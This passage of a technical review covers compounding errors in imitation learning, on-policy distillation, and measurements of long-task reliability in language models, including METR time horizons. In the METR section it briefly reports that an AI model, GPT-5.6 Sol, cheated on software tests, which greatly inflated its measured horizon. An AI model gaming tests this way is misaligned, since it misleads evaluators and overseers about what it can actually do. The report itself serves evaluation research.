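T can drop out, even though the older bound has a factor of T², because training quickly rules out the kind of student that makes the older bound quadratic. For example, two students could each be wrong on 1% of the expert's steps in a 100-step task. The first makes a single mistake in every trajectory. The second makes no mistakes in 99 trajectories out of 100 and gets every step of the last one wrong. The quadratic bound depends only on the error rate, so it has to allow for the first student. But every demonstration contains evidence against that student, so training will reject it almost immediately. Training on a hundred demonstrations might not rule out the second student, but it fails in only 1% of trajectories.

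If rewards add up over the steps, R grows with T, and the bound grows only linearly with T. DAgger's bound also grows linearly when mistakes are easy to recover from. If each step has its own parameters, log |Π| grows with T as well, and the growth becomes quadratic again.

Foster and colleagues also proved a limit on what querying the expert can achieve. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which any mistake can be repaired with a loss of at most 1. Every algorithm, online or offline, falls short on such tasks by at least a constant times T/n. No online method can therefore improve on cloning's guarantee for every problem that meets the conditions, though it can still do better on particular problems. DAgger, for example, keeps its advantage when each step has separate parameters. In another of their examples, one state reveals which expert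 the student is imitating, but the expert never goes there. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state learns the task almost at once, while cloning and DAgger both miss the state.

Language models usually sample their tokens, so a result about deterministic experts doesn't directly apply to them. For a stochastic expert, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. It still doesn't depend on T if the total reward is bounded. If rewards add up over the steps, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, and in the worst case online access doesn't prevent this.

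### Walker2d, BeamRider and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right by moving its joints. BeamRider is an Atari game. The expert in each was a neural network, and the student had the same architecture but started from new random weights, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1 at every length.

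For a given number of demonstrations, the Walker2d student's shortfall did not depend on the length of the walk. In BeamRider, the shortfall fell slightly as the game got longer.

In a language task, the student received a string containing three kinds of brackets and had to close the open ones in the right order. Here, its shortfall did grow with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's complexity, since the size of the network's weights suggests that closing longer strings takes a more complex policy. The bound then depends on T again, through log |Π|.

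The Walker2d and BeamRider results are good evidence that errors don't have to compound when the conditions hold, since the experiment was set up to satisfy them. They are weaker evidence about agents. A longer walk repeats the same motion, but a longer software task usually involves more files and more interdependent decisions, so it probably has more in common with the brackets.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

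A small model that copies a much larger one usually can't reproduce its behavior exactly, whatever its weights. This is *misspecification*, and Rohatgi and colleagues studied what it does to next-token training. They compare the trained student with the best student that the architecture allows:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*) + \text{statistical error}.$$

More data shrinks the statistical error toward zero but doesn't change C. If C were 1, training would find the best available student given enough data. For ordinary next-token training, C grows at least in proportion to T, even for well-behaved models. The upper bound on C is about T log W, where W is the largest ratio between the teacher's probability for an action and the student's.

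Log loss can pick the wrong student. Suppose each task has 100 steps and the teacher always acts the same way in a given situation. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 999 tasks out of 1,000. On the last one, it gives each of the teacher's actions a probability of 0.1. Its loss on that task is 100 × log 10, or about 230, which raises its average loss to 0.23. Student B has an 82% chance of following the teacher through every step of any given task, for an average loss of 0.20. Minimizing the loss therefore selects B, although B strays from the teacher on 18% of attempts and A on about 0.1%. If each task had 200 steps, A's average loss would be 0.46, and minimizing the loss would select a rival that strayed on more than a third of attempts.

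The bound on the reward shortfall grows with the square root of C, so the effect on reward is smaller than the factor C suggests. If the best available student would lose at most 1 percentage point of success, next-token training could lose 10 points at T = 100 and 32 points at T = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The recorded trajectories do contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant by replacing the log loss with a bounded one. But it must compare candidate students against each other on whole trajectories, which makes it impractical for large models. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better than next-token training in general, even for a simple class of linear models. A smaller improvement is possible for sequences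 of zeros and ones, where learning K tokens at a time reduces the factor to about T/K, but the computation grows steeply with K.

Some online methods face the same barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues define an *iterative learner* as a method that fixes the policy for each step in order, using only the teacher's behavior up to that step and the policies already fixed. They prove that on some problems with separate parameters for each step, every iterative learner loses a factor proportional to T, even if it knows the teacher's exact probabilities. Forward training, which uses a separate policy for each step, is an iterative learner, so training on the student's own states is not enough to avoid this loss.

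Rohatgi and colleagues point out a weakness in the theorem. In their construction, the best student's squared distance from the teacher is 2<sup>−T</sup>. At 100 steps this is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The result rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it doesn't show that they ever do much worse than the best student. The lower bound for ordinary offline next-token training doesn't have this weakness.

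Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether online methods that are not iterative learners can do better. They define these as methods in which the policy at one step can depend on what the teacher does at later steps. AggreVaTe is one, because its labels are the costs that the expert incurs while finishing the task. DAgger and on-policy distillation also qualify when they train one network for all steps, since an example from step 80 then changes the weights that the network uses at step 1. Nearly all language-model training uses one network for all steps, so the theorem does not cover most of the online methods that developers use.

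An example from Foster and colleagues suggests that online training would help a student too limited to represent the expert. In the example's two-step task, the expert's first move is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but the right response to a poor first move is simple. A cloned student has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a large number of demonstrations. A student trained with DAgger needs only a handful of attempts, because it can learn the response without perfecting the first move. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and the student in it could in principle represent the expert. But a small model might benefit in the same way from learning to repair the mistakes it can't avoid.

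### When the teacher makes random mistakes

Misspecification can't be the only reason why on-policy distillation often beats cloning in practice, because it also does so when the teacher and the student share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that mistakes by the teacher explain the difference. In their model, the teacher takes the action of an ideal "clean" expert with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution ν:

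$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

The student sees only the noisy teacher but tries to match the clean expert. To give offline learning its best chance, Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the student knows both η and ν. It can then look for the clean policy whose noisy version fits the recordings best. Up to a constant, their bound on its squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is

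$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number κ limits how much more often the noise produces an action than the policies under comparison do, counting only actions that those policies use. It is 1 when they are deterministic. The second factor multiplies the number of demonstrations needed, and it grows exponentially with T:

| Noise per step (η) | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
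|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 190 | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The factor is harmless as long as the teacher makes less than about one mistake per attempt, but it becomes enormous when the teacher makes slightly more. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

This is because one mistake can make the rest of an attempt useless for training. With a 5% chance of noise at each step, only about one in 170 attempts of 100 steps has no noisy step. If a mistake leads to states where the teacher's actions carry no information about the task, the student can learn what to do at step 100 only from those rare attempts.

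Online, the student chooses the actions and the teacher only supplies labels, so a mistake by the teacher spoils one label and has no effect on the next state. At each state the student reaches, about 95% of the labels are still right. To compare the student with the noisy teacher, Sriraman and colleagues add the same noise to the student's action probabilities. They measure the distance between this noisy student and the noisy teacher on the states that the student reaches without the noise. They show that, with κ bounded, the original student's distance from the clean expert is at most that distance multiplied by a constant and by (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)². For η = 5% and κ = 1, the last factor is 1.16, whatever the length of the task.

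Training still has to make the distance between the two noisy policies small. The team's algorithm for this, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), needs a number of attempts that grows with T², while the proven minimum grows with T. If the clean expert is deterministic, a variant of NAIL has a guarantee that doesn't depend on T, even if the student doesn't know the noise. This variant requires that no single wrong action can become as likely as the right one.

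How far this applies to agents depends on whether the teacher recovers from its mistakes. A strong coding agent that edits the wrong file will often undo the edit after a test fails. The rest of the session is then still useful, and it includes a recovery, which flawless demonstrations lack. The exponential result matters most for mistakes that the teacher doesn't detect, such as a wrong number early in a long calculation.

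### Modular addition and grade-school math

NAIL keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network, so for their experiments Sriraman and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on a loss based on their theory. With this loss, the student always writes its most probable token, as it would when answering test questions, whereas in standard on-policy distillation (OPD) it samples each token at random from its own probabilities. Training then compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's text. Sriraman and colleagues tried both the NAIL loss and the standard OPD loss with forward KL and with reverse KL.

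In the first task, a small transformer added 31 digits modulo 7, writing the running total after each one. The clean teacher was almost perfect. The noisy teacher replaced its token with a random digit 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total it produced only random digits. Only about 0.3% of the noisy teacher's demonstrations had no errors.

With the clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. With the noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, but cloning and both versions of standard OPD learned nothing, even after 3 million examples.

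The test's design put standard OPD at a disadvantage. The teacher also gave random labels whenever the student's running total was wrong. A student that samples its tokens at random makes such errors often, so it gets little useful feedback. For this reason, standard OPD with forward KL stayed near chance even with no noise added. Real teachers can often still give useful feedback on a partly wrong answer, so the test is better evidence for the theory's claim about cloning than for NAIL's advantage over standard OPD.

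Cloning's results were more mixed with shorter sums and lower noise levels. As expected, it did worse once most demonstrations contained an error, but in some intermediate cases it learned faster with a little noise than from clean data. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise exposed the student to unusual states, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did for ALVINN.

The second task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with training problems from a separate collection. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B, and the student was Gemma 3 270M, which solved 9% of the test problems before training. The "clean" teacher sampled at temperature 1, the usual setting, and solved about 60%. The "noisy" teacher sampled at temperature 4, which makes improbable tokens much more common, and solved none.

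With the clean teacher, all the online methods did much better than cloning. The two that used forward KL reached about 40%, and the reverse KL versions ended slightly lower. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard OPD dropped to around zero, while the NAIL versions rose above the student's original 9%.

A teacher at temperature 4 often writes strings of random characters, and no developer would choose to train a student on them. The clean condition is closer to normal practice, and there the online methods did better without any added noise. Sriraman and colleagues think misspecification is the likely cause, since the student has about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher. Their most realistic evidence therefore favors online training but does little to support their noise-based explanation.

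### When actions are continuous

A robot arm or a car takes continuous actions, such as a torque or a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that with such actions, cloning errors can compound exponentially even when the system looks easy to control.

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the chance that the student and the expert never disagree. Two policies can choose exactly the same token, but a student choosing steering angles can get within a thousandth of a degree of the expert at every step and still never match it exactly. It then disagrees with a deterministic expert on every attempt, which makes the bound useless. How well the student performs depends instead on whether these small differences stay small.

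Simchowitz and colleagues study *stable* systems, in which the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The students are "simple", meaning that their average action changes smoothly with the state, they don't use the history, and any randomness they add is the same in every state. For some of these systems, the student's error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05<sup>T</sup> times the error that the best method could reach on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, 1.05<sup>T</sup> is about 130. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

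The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, and after the first step or so the expert is shown responding only to the second coordinate. A student that copies this response also cancels an interaction between the coordinates that helped to keep the first of the two systems stable. Whether an error in the first coordinate grows then depends on how the student responds to it, and the demonstrations never show how to respond to such an error.

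Let a be the strength of this response. With one choice of numbers in the construction, each step multiplies the error by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second. No value meets both conditions, and the student can't determine which system it is in. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the error grows by 15% per step in either system, or about a thousandfold over 50 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but then the student would no longer be imitating the expert.

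This explains why less simple policies can help. *Action chunking*, a common technique in robotics, has the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out without observing the state in between. During a chunk, the student can't react to its own error, so the system's natural stability has time to shrink that error.

Randomness that depends on the state can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which the right correction for an error x is either +ρx or −ρx, and the student isn't given the sign. If it picks one at random at each step, it has a 50% chance per step of removing the error completely. A wrong choice makes the error larger, but the chance of ten wrong choices in a row is less than one in a thousand. *Diffusion policies*, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, can represent a choice between two very different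 actions like these. A policy with memory can do better, because it can infer the right correction from how the system responded to its last action.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system they had built to be difficult for cloning, so the results don't show how common such systems are. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The clone's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its errors in actual use rose, so a developer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought training was going well. Over longer runs, random actions beat all the learned policies, because the system settles down on its own.

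The Walker2d result suggests that they may not be typical. Cloning worked there at every length Foster and colleagues tried, but their bound doesn't explain why, because Walker2d has continuous actions and a deterministic expert. One possible reason is that the demonstrations covered enough of the nearby states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential error when the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert keeps the system stable. They also show that if the system is unstable when left alone, exponential error can be unavoidable for every offline method, including those that use chunking or memory.

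### Which case fits a small model copying a large agent

The table summarizes these results. "Offline" means the student learns only from recordings, and "online" means it can also query the teacher about states it reaches itself.

| Assumptions | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Student can match a deterministic expert, shared parameters, bounded total reward | Shortfall doesn't depend on T | No general improvement |
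| Same, but rewards add up over steps | Shortfall grows with T | No general improvement, even if mistakes are cheap to repair |
| Same, but with separate parameters for each step | Shortfall grows with T² | Grows with T if mistakes are cheap to repair |
| Student can't match the teacher | Next-token training multiplies the smallest possible squared distance by about T, however much data there is | Same factor in the worst case for forward training and other iterative learners; open for the rest |
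| Teacher makes random mistakes and the student aims for its clean behavior | Data needed grows exponentially with T | Data needed grows with T² at most, and in some cases not at all |
| Continuous actions, simple student, narrow demonstrations | Error can grow exponentially with T, even in stable systems | Not covered by the theorem |

The row for a student that can't match its teacher best describes a small language model copying a large agent. Such a model chooses among discrete tokens and sees the history of the session, so the results on continuous control don't carry over directly. It uses the same parameters at every step, and its tasks often end in a single pass or fail, which satisfies two of Foster and colleagues' three conditions. It fails the third, which requires that the student be able to represent the teacher. The row on random mistakes also applies to some extent, especially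 if the teacher doesn't notice some of its own errors in long sessions.

For that main case, theory gives clear reason to worry about offline training but no proof that on-policy distillation does better. The barrier for iterative learners doesn't formally apply to a single network trained on its own attempts, but nobody has proved that such a network avoids the factor of T. Whether it does in practice has to be tested experimentally.

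## Measurements of error growth in language models on long tasks

Language models fail more often on longer tasks. In one controlled experiment, this was partly because errors compounded, with the models making more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. On realistic software tasks, more of the evidence suggests that some tasks are too hard for the model. It is unclear how much compounding adds there, because the public data record whether an attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong.

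### LeCun's exponential argument

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from the slides. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

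$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

This falls toward zero as n grows. Applied to the steps of an agent's task, the formula gives these limits:

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic lesson from the same arithmetic. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

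The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which LeCun added that training can reduce e, the error rate per token, but can't eliminate the problem. That is true under his assumptions, but if e is small enough, failures become likely only in answers longer than people need. With an e of 0.007%, a 10,000-token answer still has about a 50% chance of being correct.

The formula assumes that e is constant, errors are independent and no error can be undone. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

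Success on long tasks depends heavily on whether the model can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an attempt that is on track goes wrong with probability 1% per step, and the model has a 20% chance per step of correcting it. The attempt then has about a 95% chance of being on track at both step 100 and step 10,000. If one mistake in ten is permanent, that chance eventually decays, but it takes a little under 700 steps to fall to 50%, compared with 69 steps without any recovery.

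*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an answer can depart from one exact sequence of words without becoming false or incoherent. LeCun's set of correct answers can contain many sequences, so this is mainly a reason to expect e, the probability that a given token takes the answer outside that set, to be small.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence between errors is a strong assumption. Without it, the expected success rate can even be higher, because at a given average error rate, mistakes that cluster in a few attempts leave more of the others error-free. Mistakes that cause more mistakes lower the success rate only where the first one was repairable, as in much of programming.

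### Early measurements in text generation

Researchers tried to measure error growth in generated text before language-model agents were common. Arora and colleagues found that exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use, makes errors accumulate and that this accumulation leads to worse text. The earlier *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch caused only a limited loss in performance, which did not grow as the preceding text got longer. The study suggests that the models have some ability to recover from a distorted history, which counteracts the effect.

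The models in the 2019 study were pure clones, trained only to predict the next word, so the result is evidence that cloning doesn't always make errors compound. However, free text can get back on topic after an odd sentence because many continuations are acceptable, whereas a wrong number early in a calculation stays wrong until it is corrected.

### Running sums with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which later steps are barely harder than early ones. They gave the model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), so the model only had to execute the plan.

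The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

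The error rate itself rose from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make every later turn wrong, unlike in Kääriäinen's sequence example.

Accuracy might have dropped because the history was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. Adding wrong answers lowered it further, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

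Larger models were more accurate on long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose.

This is strong evidence that mistakes can cause more mistakes in a language model, because the researchers chose the mistakes themselves and kept the task the same. The mechanism may differ from that in the classical theory. A cloned driving model fails when it drifts from the center of the lane because its training data has no examples from there. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model fails because it has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a string of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

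The effect disappeared in this test when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may start afresh each turn because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the history.

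In the team's other tests, prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, which fits the idea of a fresh start. Telling models to check their previous total worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the check, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes.

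Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Using reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 additions.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the pattern appeared in something like 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world). These figures are rough and may be too high, because the team searched for agents that kept repeating a mistake, and an agent that never knew how to do the task will also do that. The same doubt applies to the loops that Lauffer and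 colleagues found in failed repair sessions.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements on realistic long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

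*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The suite has 228 tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no valid human times for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

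GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is a 180-fold increase over GPT-4, so LeCun's e has fallen a lot, whatever its value is for these models.

By mid-2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five tasks are that long. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026)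 reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on November 20, 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

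Horizons also seem much shorter on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam lists the objection that nobody could fulfill some real requests, which may be true, but differences this large still suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

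### Ord's half-life and the evidence against it

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

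An agent with a five-hour horizon would complete 25% of ten-hour tasks and 6% of twenty-hour tasks. One reason Ord gives for this pattern is that a task is a series of steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. His model has the same form as LeCun's formula, but measures length in human minutes instead of tokens.

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate (or *hazard*) can change with length:

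$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model tested, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and a k of about 0.37 for the human testers. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k = 0.6, the agent with the five-hour horizon does better on long tasks than under a constant hazard, completing 20% of twenty-hour tasks instead of 6%. It does worse on short ones, reaching 99% reliability only on tasks of about 16 seconds instead of 4 minutes.

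A falling hazard sounds like the opposite of compounding, and of what happened in the running-sum test. But METR's data don't show when in an attempt an agent failed. Hamilton inferred the hazard by comparing success on shorter and longer tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the hazard never changes within a task. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest:

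| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success overall | Constant hazard with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 79% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 2% |

Overall success is lower than the constant-hazard model predicts on short tasks and much higher on long ones, just as in METR's data.

METR's repeated runs suggest that such a mixture is real, with GPT-5 able to do some tasks and unable to do others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, only one task in 64 would show six successes out of six. Self-conditioning can't explain the consistent results either, because the first slip would still be random.

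Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. This is another problem for the constant-hazard model, under which an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks. Human time may be a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, since METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people and often write code in one go.

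Task length may therefore mostly measure difficulty. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating length much like a chess rating, with the agent and the task as the two players. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t). This gives the five-hour agent a 20% chance on a twenty-hour task, the same as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, without assuming step-by-step failure.

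The choice of curve matters much more at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's data therefore aren't enough to determine how long a task can be if an agent has to be almost certain of success.

### Which data could tell the explanations apart

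A success curve can fall with length because of independent slips, because of self-conditioning, or because longer tasks contain harder steps, often late ones. A programmer may write ten functions easily and then struggle to make them work together. Each explanation makes different predictions about individual steps:

| Explanation | Error rate after a clean history | Effect of planting mistakes in the history | Where repeated runs fail |
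|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | The same at every step | None | In different places |
| Self-conditioning | The same at every step | More errors | In different places at first, then in clusters |
| Harder late steps | Higher at the late steps | None | At the same late steps |

To test whether one mistake causes another, researchers have to change the agent's history themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did. Comparing how often an agent errs before and after its first mistake isn't enough. Hard tasks produce both first mistakes and later ones, so errors would cluster even if none caused another.

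In a coding task, researchers could start the agent at turn 40 from a history with no mistakes. If it still fails there, turn 40 is hard in itself. They could then add a wrong edit to the history, along with a later turn that undoes it, so that the code is the same in both versions. Any additional failures would come from the record of the mistake in the history, not from damage to the code. A third version that leaves the wrong edit in place would show how much harder the task becomes when the agent must also repair the code.

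Even good measurements of frontier models would provide little evidence about pure cloning, because developers train these models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, which gives them practice in situations that their own mistakes created. METR's horizons therefore don't show how far a student could get by copying alone, and the steady accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models may come from that practice. A fairer test of cloning would train two copies of the same starting model, one on a teacher's sessions and the other on its own attempts with feedback from the same teacher. Both would then continue from the same histories, with and without planted mistakes. If cloning causes errors to compound, the planted mistakes should lower the clone's performance more than the other model's.

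## On-policy distillation in experiments on single responses

DAgger needs an expert that can name the right action in any state the student reaches. A language-model teacher comes close to this with little compute, because it can calculate the probability of every possible next token after any text, including text full of the student's mistakes. Researchers first tried on-policy distillation on translation, summarization and math problems, where the student writes a single response without interacting with an environment.

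### Scheduled sampling, ImitKD and MiniLLM

An early attempt used no teacher. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained a network to caption images by randomly giving it, before each word, either the correct previous word or one taken from its own predictions. The probability of receiving the correct word fell during training, much as β does in DAgger. This raised BLEU-4, a 100-point measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the network's own words gave a score of 11.2, because an untrained network learns little from its own bad output.

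The network was still trained to predict the next word of the human caption, whatever it had written itself. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that this makes the method inconsistent, meaning that it is not guaranteed to learn the true distribution of captions even with unlimited data. Some of the gain may also have come from noise alone, since using random words instead of the network's own also raised the score, to 29.2.

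In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) used a teacher model to supply training targets that fit the student's own partial outputs. They first tested whether the teacher could recover from the student's mistakes, as DAgger's theory requires. On German-to-English translation, a small student scored 28.6 BLEU and a large teacher scored 33.8. When the student started each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4, so the teacher closed just over half of the gap.

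The ImitKD method gradually replaces the training examples with the student's own translations. At each position, the teacher supplies either its most likely next word or its full distribution over next words. Unlike DAgger, ImitKD trains on each batch only once.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to general language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reverse KL over whole responses. The reward for a token is the sum of the log-probability gaps between teacher and student from that token to the end, so a token is also penalized for problems it causes later. This made training unstable. Small students learned to write very short responses or repeated phrases to which the teacher gave high probability. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues mixed some of the teacher's probabilities into the sampling and averaged the later gaps instead of summing them. Without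 the averaging, the student's score on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with reference answers, fell from 27.4 to 17.4.

With these fixes, MiniLLM beat standard distillation in almost every comparison. On one set of instructions graded by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter student trained with MiniLLM got 76.4% of the reference answers' score. The same student got 73.6% after cloning, and its 13-billion-parameter teacher got 79.0%.

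### Generalized knowledge distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced a simpler method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which has two settings. One is the student-data fraction λ, the share of training text that the student writes itself. The other is the divergence D, which measures how far apart the teacher's and student's next-token distributions are. For a prompt x and a response y, GKD minimizes

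$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[\bar D(y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{student}}\big[\bar D(y)\big],$$

$$\bar D(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i}),\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

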